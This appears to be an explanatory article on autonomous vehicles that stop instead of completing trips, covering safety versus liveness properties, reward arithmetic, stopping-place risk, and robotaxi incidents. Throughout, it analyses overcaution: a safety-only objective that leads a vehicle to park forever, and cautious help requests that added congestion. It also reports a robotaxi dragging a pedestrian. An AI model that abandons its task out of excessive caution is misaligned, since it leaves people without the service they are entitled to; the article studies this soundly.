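# When the safe action defeats the purpose: the emergency-lane stop of an autonomous vehicle

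## Why the safest action can fail the task

In an autonomous vehicle, software drives in place of a person. Designers have to give the software an objective that defines which drives are good and which are bad. The objective should almost always include avoiding collisions and reaching the destination. Reaching the destination is the task for which people send the vehicle out. Sunberg and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Improving Automated Driving through Planning with Human Internal States*, simulated a car crossing a four-lane freeway and observed that safety and efficiency usually conflict. Driving slowly and yielding to others tends to be safer, but it takes longer.

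In a stock example that takes this conflict to its extreme, a vehicle is travelling on a motorway with an emergency lane, the strip at the side (the British hard shoulder) reserved for breakdowns and emergencies. The vehicle can pull into this lane at any time. If its only objective is to avoid collisions, the best thing it can do is pull over and stay there, so it never arrives. Nobody has established who first used the example. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), three researchers at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, made a similar point in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. A car with other cars on every side cannot guarantee that none of them will hit it. They wrote that this situation occurs on every highway with more than two lanes, and that forbidding it "amounts to staying in the parking lot".

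Designers build automated vehicles so that stopping is always an option. *Decision-Making for Automated Vehicles Using a Hierarchical Behavior-Based Arbitration Scheme* (2020) describes a vehicle with a behaviour named SafeStop, which takes over after a system failure or when no other behaviour offers a feasible command. *Rules of the Road* (Cai, Phan-Minh and colleagues, 2020) sets out a traffic protocol in which every vehicle must always be able to brake to a complete halt as its backup plan. Engineers call this stopped state a minimal risk condition. Keeping the option to stop is sensible, but a vehicle whose only objective is safety will always favour stopping.

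### Safety properties and liveness properties

Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, drew the distinction behind the example while studying programs in which several processes run at once. He separated two types of statement that a programmer has to prove about them. A safety property states that something will not happen, and a liveness property states that something must happen. Partial correctness, one of his safety properties, means that a program given the correct input cannot stop without having produced the correct output. A program that runs forever and produces nothing meets this condition, so the programmer must also prove that the program terminates, which is a liveness property. *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 2024) describes safety as what a program may do and liveness as what it must eventually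 do.

For the vehicle, "never collide" is a safety property and "eventually arrive" is a liveness property. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) defines both terms precisely enough to test this example. It treats a run of a system as an infinite sequence of states, with the last state repeated forever if the system halts. A property is a set of such sequences. It is a safety property if every sequence that violates it has a finite beginning after which every continuation also violates it. It is a liveness property if every finite beginning has some continuation that satisfies it.

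A do-nothing policy keeps the vehicle parked, or stops it on the way and never moves it again. The run of a vehicle that stays parked is an endless sequence of "parked" states. A run violates "never collide" only if some finite beginning of it contains a collision. Every finite beginning of this run contains only "parked", so the property holds. "Eventually arrive" requires just one state in which the vehicle is at its destination, and it fails because the run has no such state. The results are the same for a vehicle that drives 5 km and then stops for good in the emergency lane.

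A parked vehicle and a perfect trip both satisfy "never collide", so the property cannot be used to rank the trip above the parked vehicle. Adding more prohibitions does not help, because a parked vehicle also never speeds, tailgates or crosses a solid line. More generally, Alpern and Schneider write that a safety property "can never require that something happens sometime". In *Principles of Model Checking*, a textbook on the automatic verification of systems, Baier and Katoen add liveness properties because an algorithm can easily fulfil a safety property by doing nothing.

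Computer Things' *Safety and Liveness Properties* (2020), a newsletter piece for programmers, repeats the rule of thumb that an idle system satisfies all safety properties. But it also counts deadlines as safety properties, because there is an identifiable moment at which a deadline passes. Both claims cannot be strictly true, since a parked vehicle breaks the rule "arrive within one hour". Doing nothing does satisfy every rule that only forbids things a moving vehicle might do.

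Baier and Katoen note that only an infinite run can violate a liveness property such as "eventually arrive". A vehicle that has stood in the emergency lane for three days might still restart, so no finite log is enough to prove a violation. If the requirement includes a deadline, a test can detect when the vehicle fails to meet it.

The driving task needs both a safety property and a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of these two kinds, and one of their examples resembles a trip. In it, an event of one type eventually happens, and all events before it are of another type. If the first type is arrival and the second is collision-free driving, the example describes what a passenger wants. A vehicle that only had to avoid collisions could stay at home, while requiring only arrival would allow it to crash on the way.

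### Policy, reward and return

"Never collide" is too strict a rule for a real road, because other drivers can force a collision. Sunberg and Kochenderfer conclude that engineers must settle for making unsafe states unlikely. That requires numbers, which usually come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards.

A policy is a rule that gives the vehicle's action, or the probabilities of its actions, in every situation. The reward is the number that the designer attaches to each step of a drive, and the return is the sum of these numbers over the whole drive. In *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) the definition of the return reads, written out,

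G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where R₁ is the first reward, R₂ the second, and γ is a discount factor, above 0 and at most 1, that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 1 the return is the plain sum. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the goal as the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards, which is the average over everything that might happen on the drive, weighted by probability.

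A designer can write a pure safety objective by giving a reward of −1 for a collision and 0 for every other step, and ending the drive if a collision occurs. Without discounting, the return is −1 or 0, and the expected return of a policy is −p, where p is its probability of collision. Staying parked has p = 0, so its expected return is 0, which is the highest possible because no reward is positive. A flawless driver, if one existed, would also get 0, and any policy with a chance of collision does worse.

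If the stop is harmless, pulling over at any moment on the motorway has an expected return of 0 from then on, while driving on has an expected return of minus the probability of a collision over the remaining kilometres. The best policy therefore stops at the first opportunity. The vehicle then stays in the emergency lane, because staying still has an expected return of 0 and rejoining the traffic would bring back the risk of a collision.

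Rewarding safety instead, say with +1 for every second without a collision, makes the problem worse. A parked vehicle collects the reward forever, so its undiscounted return is infinite. *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents discounting as the remedy for tasks that have no end. With γ = 0.999, the parked vehicle's return is 1 / (1 − 0.999) = 1,000. A 20 km trip at 100 km/h lasts 720 seconds. If arrival ends the drive, a collision-free trip earns (1 − 0.999⁷²⁰) / (1 − 0.999), or about 513, so the vehicle loses almost half of its possible return by arriving.

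### Three policies for one trip

The figures below describe one 20 km trip under three policies. They are invented and were chosen only to make the arithmetic easy.

| Policy | Probability of collision | Probability of arrival | Probability of a safe stop without arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Careful driving | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.98 | 0.019999 |
| Hasty driving | 1 in 100,000 | 0.995 | 0.00499 |

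Each trip ends in one of the three ways, so every row adds up to 1. Over a million trips, careful driving produces 980,000 arrivals, 19,999 safe stops and, on average, one collision. Hasty driving produces 995,000 arrivals, 4,990 safe stops and ten collisions. Parking produces no arrivals.

One collision in a million trips of this length is one in 20 million km. For comparison, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put a human driver's chance of a fatal accident at one in a million per hour. At the average speed they assume, 30 miles per hour, that is one fatal accident in about 48 million km. The table includes collisions of every kind, and minor ones are far more common than fatal ones, so "careful driving" here means very good driving.

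Parking has the fewest collisions and the fewest arrivals, hasty driving has the most of both, and careful driving falls in between. All three policies are therefore Pareto-optimal, a term Sunberg and Kochenderfer use for a solution in which no objective can improve unless another gets worse. A designer therefore cannot dismiss parking as simply inferior. To rule it out, someone has to decide how much to value arrival or how much risk is acceptable.

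### Failing the task and being unsafe

People easily confuse two complaints about an autonomous vehicle that stops in the emergency lane. The first is that the stop fails the task, however safe it is. Even if the vehicle stops in a wide, well-lit bay behind a crash barrier, its passengers are still not where they wanted to go. The second is that the stop itself may be dangerous, because the vehicle is standing close to fast traffic. Whether it is dangerous depends on the road, the light and where the vehicle stops. Sunberg and Kochenderfer similarly warn that caution of a kind human drivers do not show can be unsafe.

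The table leaves out the second complaint. Its result also depends heavily on the assumption that a stop is harmless, which the next section tests. Suppose that every stop, including parking, carries a collision probability q. Parking then has a risk of q, while careful driving has its earlier risk of 0.000001 plus 0.019999 × q for the trips that end in a stop. The two are equal when q is about 1.02 in a million. Above that figure careful driving is safer, so even a pure safety objective would favour it over parking. That would be a coincidence, because the objective would still assign no value to arrival. On a road with a safer place to stop, it would favour the stop again.

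### What a combined objective has to achieve

Any objective that combines safety with arrival has to make the vehicle drive when driving is safe enough. This rules out parking, as well as milder forms of excessive caution. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want their rules for careful driving, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, to be useful as well as sound. A rule that let a car change lanes only into a gap so large that nobody else had to adjust would not be useful, they argue, because in most societies the car would block traffic. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020) states in formal logic that a car that wants to change lanes may wait for a while but ought not to hold out for the perfect gap.

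The vehicle must also stop when driving is not safe enough, for instance when a sensor fails or fog closes in. A vehicle rewarded only for arriving would keep driving in these conditions and risk more collisions. In the table, hasty driving has both the most arrivals and the most collisions. Some of the 19,999 safe stops under careful driving were presumably the right decision, but the table does not show how many because it records how each trip ended and not why.

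Designers can easily overlook, more than any other requirement, that the vehicle must move on once the reason for stopping has gone. A vehicle that pulls over in morning fog is right to stop, but it fails its task if it is still there in the afternoon sun. In Alpern and Schneider's terms, this requirement is a leads-to property, meaning that every event of one kind must eventually bring about an event of another. It is also a liveness property, so prohibitions alone cannot guarantee it. It may also be harder to guarantee than safety. Cai and colleagues observe that Responsibility-Sensitive Safety does not guarantee progress. For their own protocol, they proved safety under all traffic conditions, but progress for every vehicle only when traffic is sparse.

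## Deciding whether to stop, and where

Designers of autonomous vehicles have to decide what counts as a reason to stop and which places are good enough to stop in. Much of the vocabulary comes from J3016, SAE International's standard for classifying automated driving into levels. The standard defines the minimal risk condition as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip "cannot or should not be continued" (quoted in García, Camacho-Torregrosa and colleagues, *Developing geometric criteria to ensure Minimal Risk Conditions for highly automated vehicles*). The minimal risk manoeuvre is the driving that brings the vehicle to that condition.

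The level of automation determines who has to bring the car to a stop. Up to level 3, a person must be ready to take over and can stop the car. A level 4 vehicle drives itself within limits its designers set, such as certain roads or weather, and a level 5 vehicle drives itself anywhere. At levels 4 and 5, there may be no person ready to take over, so García and colleagues, who are highway engineers, expect the system to always be able to reach a minimal risk condition by itself.

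The term "minimal risk" suggests a safer stop than the definition requires. *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019), from an industry group called the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium, notes that J3016 has no criteria for whether a particular stop is acceptable in a particular situation. A car in a parking bay and a car standing in the middle lane of a motorway can both be in a minimal risk condition. The definition also covers only the end state, which a car might reach through a dangerous lane change. García and colleagues report that BSI, the British standards body, has a broader concept, the "minimal risk event", which covers the trigger, the manoeuvre and the stop.

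### What the rules require

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car on motorways while a driver stays available. If the driver does not respond to a request to take over, the system must carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre and stop the car. An older UN working definition, listed on the vehicle-regulation website GlobalAutoRegs, also describes the manoeuvre as a response to a driver who fails to respond. ISO 23793, an international standard for these manoeuvres, starts with the simplest ones, a stop straight ahead and a stop within the lane.

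A vehicle with nobody at the wheel needs different rules, and as of October 2026 the UN's rules for such vehicles are not yet in force. *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report in The Korea Herald, reports that a UN forum approved the same rules under two treaties in June. Countries in the 1958 agreement accept each other's vehicle approvals. The United States, Canada and China voted under the 1998 agreement, which has no such mutual recognition.

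On 30 July the United Nations (2026) sent the text to the members of the 1958 agreement as draft Regulation 185. Unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, it will take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. The 1998 agreement is less binding. According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, each member country should start bringing the rules into national law but may decline if it gives its reasons in writing.

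The new rules do not give designers a complete procedure for stopping. According to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the rules rely less on pass-or-fail tests than on audited management, monitoring in service and a safety case, which is the manufacturer's documented argument that the system is safe. Summaries on GlobalAutoRegs (2026) show that the draft also replaces "minimal risk manoeuvre" in places with the more modest and more accurate "fallback to a mitigated risk condition".

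SAE pointed out a gap in the reporting duties in April 2026. Its paper, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), notes that manufacturers have to report a vehicle that fails to reach the required condition but not one that reaches it in an unsafe place, a term the regulation does not define. If that reading still holds for the final text, the reports will show how often vehicles failed to stop properly but will miss many of the stops that put people in danger.

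The draft does include a requirement on unreasonable disruption of traffic. According to British guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, ordinary interactions, such as waiting at an unprotected turn, do not breach it. The requirement gives manufacturers a reason to avoid stops in a traffic lane, but it probably does little about a vehicle that stays in the emergency lane for hours, because such a vehicle may hardly disrupt anyone.

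### Reasons to stop

Some reasons to stop are known well in advance. A level 4 vehicle approaching the end of the roads it was designed for can plan its stop several kilometres ahead, and it may be able to do the same for a forecast storm. But sudden heavy snow can take the vehicle outside its operational design domain (the conditions it was designed for) within seconds, which leaves far less choice about where to stop.

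Faults vary just as much. In *General Fail-Safe Emergency Stopping for Highly Automated Vehicles*, Beyerer, Doll and colleagues describe faults ranging from a broken headlight to a lightning strike that disables all the electronics. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium accepts that a vehicle with a fault may sometimes finish its trip, perhaps at a lower speed or only on certain types of road, if backup systems can do the work of the failed part. A fault is therefore a reason to compare the options, and stopping will not always be the right one.

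Uncertainty can require a stop even when no single part has clearly failed. The consortium's examples include redundant sensors that contradict one another and an insect swarm that blinds many sensors at once. The software may also fail to find a way forward. The test vehicle in *Design and Formal Verification of a Safe Stop Supervisor* (Krook, Svensson and colleagues, 2019) starts a safe stop if its satellite positioning fails or a planner cannot produce a path.

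Bad weather makes both driving on and stopping more dangerous. Fog reduces the range of the vehicle's cameras, but it also makes a stationary vehicle harder for other drivers to see. If a designer raises the estimated risk of driving in fog but not the estimated risk of stopping, the vehicle will stop too readily.

### Places to stop

García and colleagues report a ranking of stopping places by risk, based on BSI's work. Designated parking areas have the lowest risk, followed by lay-bys, emergency lanes, soft shoulders, side roads, and bus or cycle lanes. Stopping in a traffic lane and blocking the road completely has the highest risk. The ranking is only a starting point, since road geometry, weather, traffic, passengers and cargo can change the risk of a particular place.

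The emergency lane is neither the best nor the worst place to stop. It is usually close, but traffic passes right beside it, and in some places it is too narrow or a barrier limits the room. García and colleagues propose adding an "emergency refuge lane" on the side away from traffic, which would put at least the width of the emergency lane between the stopped vehicle and the traffic. It would hold several vehicles, whereas the emergency areas on English motorways are designed for one.

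To find out how much space such a lane needs, the researchers had people drive three cars into a 2.7-metre-wide space behind a parked car. Each car made ten stops at each of three target speeds (10, 20 and 30 km/h). The researchers chose low speeds because they assumed that a vehicle with a fault would creep along the emergency lane and enter the refuge at no more than 30 km/h. Because people drove working cars, the tests cannot show how accurately a vehicle with a failed sensor would park.

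Leaving at the next exit takes the vehicle away from fast traffic altogether. García and colleagues suggest building parking areas, or "safe harbours", on unused land at junctions. These are safer than a refuge lane and have more room, but the vehicle must still be able to drive well enough to reach them. The operator's depot has the added advantage of mechanics on site, but it is usually the longest drive.

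Sometimes a vehicle has no choice but to stop in the traffic lane. As late as 2018, this was also the normal emergency response of some cars on sale. Safe-D's *Autonomous Emergency Navigation to a Safe Roadside Location*, a Virginia Tech project, named the Cadillac CT6 with Super Cruise and the Tesla Model S as examples.

The industry consortium preferred parking outside the lanes and accepted a stop in the travel path in these circumstances:

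- Slow, dense traffic keeps the vehicle from reaching the roadside before its reserve power runs out.
- A broken axle, a failed actuator, or badly conflicting sensor data makes further driving unsafe.
- The system loses many sensors or its backup power, or detects a cyberattack it cannot counter.
- The vehicle has been in a collision and the damage prevents it from moving out of traffic.
- Extreme snow or rain sets in suddenly, or a flood or obstruction blocks the way and there is no usable shoulder.

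The consortium also discussed a button that lets passengers demand an immediate stop, for instance because of a fire in the cabin. It did not count such a stop as a minimal risk condition, since the automated system had not failed. For other stops, it asked standards bodies to work out when a vehicle should give up trying to park and stop in its lane. Without such a criterion, a vehicle might drive on for too long with a serious fault, or stop in its lane when it could have reached the roadside.

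### Comparing the risks

A designer can compare the options by adding up the risks of each. For a stop at the nearest place, the sum is

risk of stopping = m + h × t + o

where m is the risk of the manoeuvre, h is the hazard per minute of standing there, t is the number of minutes until recovery, and o is the harm to others, such as a collision between two cars that brake for the stopped vehicle. Recovery means that someone tows or repairs the vehicle, or that it can drive away by itself. For driving on to a better place, the sum is

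risk of going on = r × d

where r is the risk per kilometre in the vehicle's present state and d is the distance. This assumes that the better place is harmless. If it is not, the designer has to add the risk of standing there too.

The vehicle from the three-policy table is 5 km into its 20 km trip when one of its sensors fails. It can pull over into the emergency lane at once or drive 4 km to a parking place beyond the next exit. Under careful driving, the table's risk is one collision in a million trips, or 0.05 in a million per kilometre. The fault makes driving 20 times as risky, so r is 1 in a million per kilometre. The manoeuvre has a risk of 0.5 in a million, harm to others adds another 0.5 in a million, and the hazard in the emergency lane is 0.1 in a million per minute. These figures, like those in the table, are invented.

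Going on to the exit has a risk of 4 in a million. The two options are equal when

t = (r × d − m − o) / h = (4 − 0.5 − 0.5) / 0.1 = 30 minutes

If help arrives in 10 minutes, the emergency lane has a total risk of 2 in a million and is the better choice. If help takes an hour, the total rises to 7 in a million and the vehicle should drive to the exit instead, even though the vehicle and the road are the same. A fleet operator can therefore make the emergency lane the safer stop by adding recovery trucks, without changing the software, but the software must have a realistic estimate of how long help will take.

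This estimate of recovery time should be the average, not the typical time, because the hazard builds up with every minute of the stop. Suppose that four recoveries in five take 15 minutes and the fifth takes two hours. The average is 36 minutes, so the exit is slightly safer over many such faults, even though most stops in the emergency lane would end well before the 30-minute mark.

More stopping places allow a finer choice. In the next table, the lay-by is 2 km away and the depot, which is next to the destination, is 15 km away. All risks are measured in collisions per million cases.

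| Stopping place | Driving there | Manoeuvre and harm to others | Hazard per minute | Total, 10 minutes | Total, 60 minutes | Total, 120 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic lane | 0 | 3 | 2 | 23 | 123 | 243 |
| Emergency lane | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 2 | 7 | 13 |
| Lay-by | 2 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 |
| Beyond the next exit | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Depot | 15 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

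The emergency lane is best for recovery times below 15 minutes, the lay-by between 15 and 90 minutes, and the exit after that. A fixed ranking of places would not show this because it leaves out the risk of getting there. Stopping in the traffic lane is far worse than the other options. With a 10-minute recovery, it would be the better choice only if the manoeuvre to the emergency lane were more than 40 times as dangerous as assumed. A broken axle might well make the manoeuvre that dangerous. This fits the consortium's list, which mostly describes vehicles that can no longer reliably steer, sense their surroundings or move.

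The result depends just as much on how serious the fault is. If the fault multiplies the risk of driving by less than five, driving the 4 km to the exit carries a risk of less than 1 in a million. Stopping in the emergency lane carries a risk of 1 in a million even before any waiting, so driving to the exit is safer however quickly help arrives. For a fault that adds no risk, such as a broken reading light, even driving the 15 km to the depot carries a risk of only 0.75 in a million.

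The stock example wrongly treats a stop in the emergency lane as harmless. With these figures, which give the lane a realistic risk, a healthy vehicle whose only objective is safety would not stop there. It would still give up its trip, but by taking the next exit, at a risk of 0.2 in a million, and parking for good.

In practice, h, the hazard per minute, is the hardest figure to obtain. A national count of deaths and injuries in crashes with stationary vehicles shows the size of the problem, but to calculate h the designer also needs to know how many minutes vehicles spent standing on the same kind of road. Ideally the data would separate day from night and wide emergency lanes from narrow ones, because a single average would make the vehicle too cautious in some conditions and too bold in others.

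Counting collisions also gives a scraped door the same weight as a lorry hitting a stationary car. If a collision in the emergency lane does twice as much harm on average as the other collisions in the calculation, h doubles to 0.2 and the break-even time against the exit falls from 30 minutes to 15. A stopped robotaxi can also harm others without a collision, for example by delaying an ambulance. To include such harm, a designer has to decide how many delays are as bad as one crash.

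### Finding a way to the stopping place

Once the vehicle has to stop, its software must steer and brake it to the chosen place. Krook and colleagues use a supervisor program that switches between the planners for normal driving and a separate planner for safe stops. Engineers prepare a library of stopping trajectories in advance, each leading from a possible state of the vehicle to a possible stopping position. When the supervisor switches to the safe-stop planner, that planner selects the trajectories that suit the current speed, discards those that would hit an obstacle, and picks the one that scores best on where the vehicle would end up and how soon.

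If this fails, the supervisor commands the vehicle to brake as hard as it can. Krook and colleagues do not generally regard the resulting stop as a minimal risk condition, but they consider it safer than driving on with a critical failure. In simulations and in tests on a real vehicle, the system stopped the vehicle at the roadside after its positioning failed.

Wang, Wu and colleagues object in *Real-Time Safe Stop Trajectory Planning via Multidimensional Hybrid A∗-Algorithm* that a library can hardly cover every state a vehicle might be in. Their planner calculates a new trajectory to a given stopping place. It first generates many smooth paths, removes those that leave the road or touch a fixed obstacle, and prefers gentle curves well clear of obstacles. It then plans the speed along the chosen path using a graph of distance against time, on which other road users appear as blocked areas.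 The planner searches for a line that passes between these areas and ends at the stopping place with a speed of zero.

In one of their simulations, the vehicle has to cross a lane with two other cars in it. The search first checks whether the vehicle can go ahead of the nearer car, rejects that option because the vehicle could not then stop in time, and selects the gap behind the car instead. The whole calculation took at most about 30 milliseconds on a laptop. But the simulated vehicle started at only 30 km/h, so the results are weak evidence of how the method would perform on a motorway.

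A sudden fault may leave the vehicle unable to sense its surroundings, so Wang and colleagues run the safe-stop planner continuously alongside the normal one. A recent trajectory is then always ready, and the vehicle follows it to the end without further sensing. The safety of the stop therefore depends on the last prediction of what other road users would do. If the planner allows for every move they might make, it treats so much of the road as occupied that it may find no path to the roadside, and the vehicle must brake fully in its own lane, the worst place to stop. If the planner assumes that others keep their speed and follow the rules, it finds more and smoother paths, but a driver who behaves differently could be in the way.

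Beyerer and colleagues plan for a more severe failure, in which all electronics stop working. Their prototype has a hydraulic brake that then engages by itself. While the electronics still work, a planning unit adjusts a valve at least every 250 milliseconds to set how hard the vehicle would brake if they failed in the next moment. The steering stays locked, so the vehicle continues on its current curve, but the lock is light enough for a person to override.

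Full braking would be simpler, and Beyerer and colleagues think it is usually best at low speed on a dry city street. But it could cause a skid on a wet road, or a rear-end collision if another car is close behind. It could also leave the vehicle on a railway crossing. Their planner can penalize stopping in such a place even if no train is in sight, because the vehicle might stand there for hours. This penalty serves the same purpose as h × t in the calculation above.

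Most of this planning concerns the next few seconds. Krook and colleagues' library of stopping positions covers only those the vehicle can reach within the planning horizon, so it does not include an exit 4 km away. Wang and colleagues leave the choice of place to a separate module with a detailed map, and call that choice a complex decision problem in its own right. The sensors cannot replace the map. The Virginia Tech project aimed for an accurate three-dimensional picture of the road within 15 to 25 metres, and a vehicle at 100 km/h covers 25 metres in 0.9 seconds. A vehicle with no map of lay-bys and exits will tend to choose the emergency lane because it has no information about better places to stop.

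### Reconsidering after the stop

The comparison changes once the vehicle has stopped. The risk of the stopping manoeuvre has passed, recovery may take longer than expected, and leaving adds the risk of rejoining traffic. García and colleagues want the system to keep reassessing whether to stay or move somewhere safer. A vehicle that stops in severe weather may have to move again if conditions get worse, provided its sensors and mechanical parts still work well enough.

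Suppose the vehicle from the calculation is in the emergency lane and a software restart repairs its sensor. Rejoining the traffic carries a risk of 0.75 in a million, again an invented figure, and driving the remaining 15 km adds another 0.75 in a million. The total equals the risk of waiting 15 minutes in the emergency lane, so if a tow truck is 20 minutes away, the vehicle would drive on even if safety were its only objective. In the lay-by, where the hazard is five times lower and only 13 km remain, the same objective would favour waiting up to 70 minutes for the truck. Safety alone therefore gives the vehicle less reason to leave a safer stopping place, so it depends more on an objective that also values arrival to resume the trip.

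Krook and colleagues show how a formal specification can allow a stop to become permanent. They used a model checker, a program that examines every possible run of a model, to test their supervisor against requirements such as

□◇Goal ∨ ◇□SafeStop ∨ ◇□EmergencyStop

Here □ means "always", ◇ means "eventually" and ∨ means "or". The vehicle satisfies the formula if it keeps reaching its goals, or if it ends up in a safe stop or an emergency stop and stays there forever. Another requirement permits a safe stop only if an error has occurred, so the vehicle can't pull over for no reason. No requirement makes the vehicle leave a stop. This was deliberate, since someone had to repair the vehicle and restart the software after each stop.

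Fog needs no repair, so a vehicle that stops for fog needs a different specification. Its designer could add

□((SafeStop ∧ ReasonGone) → ◇Driving)

where ∧ means "and" and → means "implies". Whenever the vehicle is in a safe stop and the reason for it has gone, it must eventually drive again. This is the leads-to property that the driving task requires, and a usable version would also need a deadline.

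The designer then has to define when the reason for stopping has gone. If the vehicle sets off at the first thin patch in the fog, it may have to pull over again a kilometre later. With the figures above, each extra stop adds a risk of 1 in a million from the manoeuvre and the harm to others, and 0.75 in a million from rejoining the traffic. Together these equal the risk of standing in the emergency lane for 17.5 minutes. It is therefore reasonable to wait a few more minutes to make sure that the fog has lifted, but not another hour.

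The layout of a parking area can make it harder to leave. García and colleagues point out that the radars that warn a reversing car of crossing traffic usually sit in the rear bumper. In a bay at right angles to the traffic, they can detect approaching vehicles before the car moves, but in a slanted bay the car may have to reverse some way first. A designer who compares two parking areas should therefore count the risk of leaving as well as entering.

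## What happened when robotaxis stopped in traffic

Most public evidence on how driverless vehicles stop comes from robotaxis, which are driverless taxis that passengers hail with an app. They work mainly on city streets, which usually have no emergency lane and where a stationary car can easily block traffic. In the most serious case so far, a robotaxi had already stopped and then did harm by moving toward a place that counted as safer under its rules.

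### Pulling over after a collision

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked hard but hit her and stopped with her underneath. It then set off again to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with serious injuries.

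Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes. Exponent found that the software had detected a collision but misclassified it as a side impact. The vehicle was programmed to pull out of traffic after a side impact instead of staying put. The software had also lost track of the woman, although her legs were still in view of one of the cameras.

Pulling over makes sense after a minor collision such as a scraped door. In the invented figures from the table of stopping places, the risk of a collision is 20 in a million for ten minutes in a traffic lane, and 2 in a million for moving to the emergency lane and standing there for ten minutes. Moving therefore lowers the risk by 18 in a million. But if dragging a person counts as one more collision, the vehicle should stay where it is when the chance that someone is under it is more than 18 in a million. After an impact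 with a pedestrian, the chance is far higher than that. The rule to pull over was safe only as long as the software classified the collision correctly.

The robotaxi's sudden stop was correct, and the dragging began when the vehicle moved again. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez et al., 2026), a survey of robotaxi incidents, wrongly attributes the further harm to the sudden stop.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, partly because the company had not been open about the dragging. In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software so that a vehicle would stay stopped after a similar collision. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

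### Waiting at dark traffic lights

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo, the self-driving unit of Google's parent company Alphabet, had a large fleet on the streets. *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post Waymo published in the following days, explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where every driver halts and then goes in turn. Occasionally, a car also sends a request for a person to confirm that it can go.

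According to Waymo, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the power cut also caused a spike in confirmation requests and then a backlog, and the delayed answers added to the existing congestion. Tandon and colleagues describe cars that stopped abruptly where they were, forcing human drivers to swerve around them. The figure of 7,000 counts only successful crossings. In its post, Waymo does not say how many cars stood waiting, how long they waited, or whether any of them held up an emergency vehicle.

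Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution in its early days, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. The calculation for stops shows how a sensible precaution could become harmful. Suppose that a confirmation lowers the probability of a collision at the junction by Δ. If h is again the hazard per minute of standing still and t the number of minutes until the answer, the request reduces the total risk only if

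Δ > h × t

If the hazard is 0.2 in a million per minute (an invented figure) and the answer takes 15 seconds, Δ has to exceed 0.05 in a million. If the answer takes five minutes, Δ has to exceed 1 in a million, 20 times as much. A car that sends the same request in both situations does not account for the risk of waiting.

Waymo's remedy was a fleet-wide software update that gives the cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". This should reduce the number of requests, but it also removes some human checks at a time when other drivers may be behaving unpredictably. Without a figure for Δ, nobody outside the company can tell whether the change makes a crossing safer overall.

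During the power cut, Waymo also paused its service, directed the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

### How many remote helpers a fleet needs

The people who answer such requests are called remote assistants. They generally advise or approve while the vehicle's software continues to drive. In teleoperation, a person drives the vehicle from a distance, so a slow or broken connection is more dangerous.

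In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey sent seven of the companies questions about this help. Markey (2026) reported to NHTSA that the companies refused to disclose how often remote assistants intervene, and that they differed widely in the qualifications they require and the connection delay they accept. He thought remote assistance might be an important backup and did not consider it unsafe in itself.

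Tandon and colleagues mention one company with 70 remote operators on duty at any time. Whether 70 is enough depends on how many requests arrive together. Suppose each request takes 30 seconds, so 70 operators can answer 140 a minute. On an ordinary day, 50 requests arrive each minute and almost none has to wait. If a power cut raises that to 200 a minute, the backlog grows by 60 every minute. After ten minutes, 600 requests are waiting, and a new one takes more than four minutes to reach an operator. Even if demand then immediately returns to normal, the operators need almost seven more minutes to clear the backlog.

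Apart from the 70 operators, these numbers are invented, but they show why the average number of requests is a poor guide to staffing. Requests about problems like a parked lorry arise independently, so they are spread over the day, but a power cut or a storm makes hundreds of cars request help at the same time.

California's legislators first tried to solve this with a fixed ratio. An early version of Senate Bill 1246 called for at least one remote driver or assistant for every three vehicles, according to the Reason Foundation's testimony, *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization*. A fleet of 3,000 cars would have needed 1,000 people on duty. The Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, objected that the ratio was not tied to measures such as requests per hour or per mile. The criticism is fair, but a rule based on average requests would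 not have accounted for the backlog in San Francisco. The final law instead requires enough communications capacity for the maximum number of simultaneous remote sessions. Its protection will depend on how companies and the DMV estimate that maximum.

### An ambulance blocked in Austin

Early on 1 March 2026, a man opened fire outside a bar on West 6th Street in Austin, Texas. A bystander's video shows a Waymo car stopped sideways across the road in front of an ambulance with its lights flashing. CBS News' *Viral Austin video renews concerns over self‑driving cars in emergencies* reports that the car moved forward a little but did not clear the way. A police officer appeared to talk to the company through the car's speaker system, then got in and drove it away.

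Waymo told FOX 7 Austin (*Austin 6th Street shooting*) that someone had hailed the car after the shooting. Near the pick-up point, the car detected that the road was blocked and began a U-turn. Another ambulance then appeared, and the car yielded mid-turn. In a slightly different statement to CBS News, Waymo described the U-turn itself as an attempt to clear the way.

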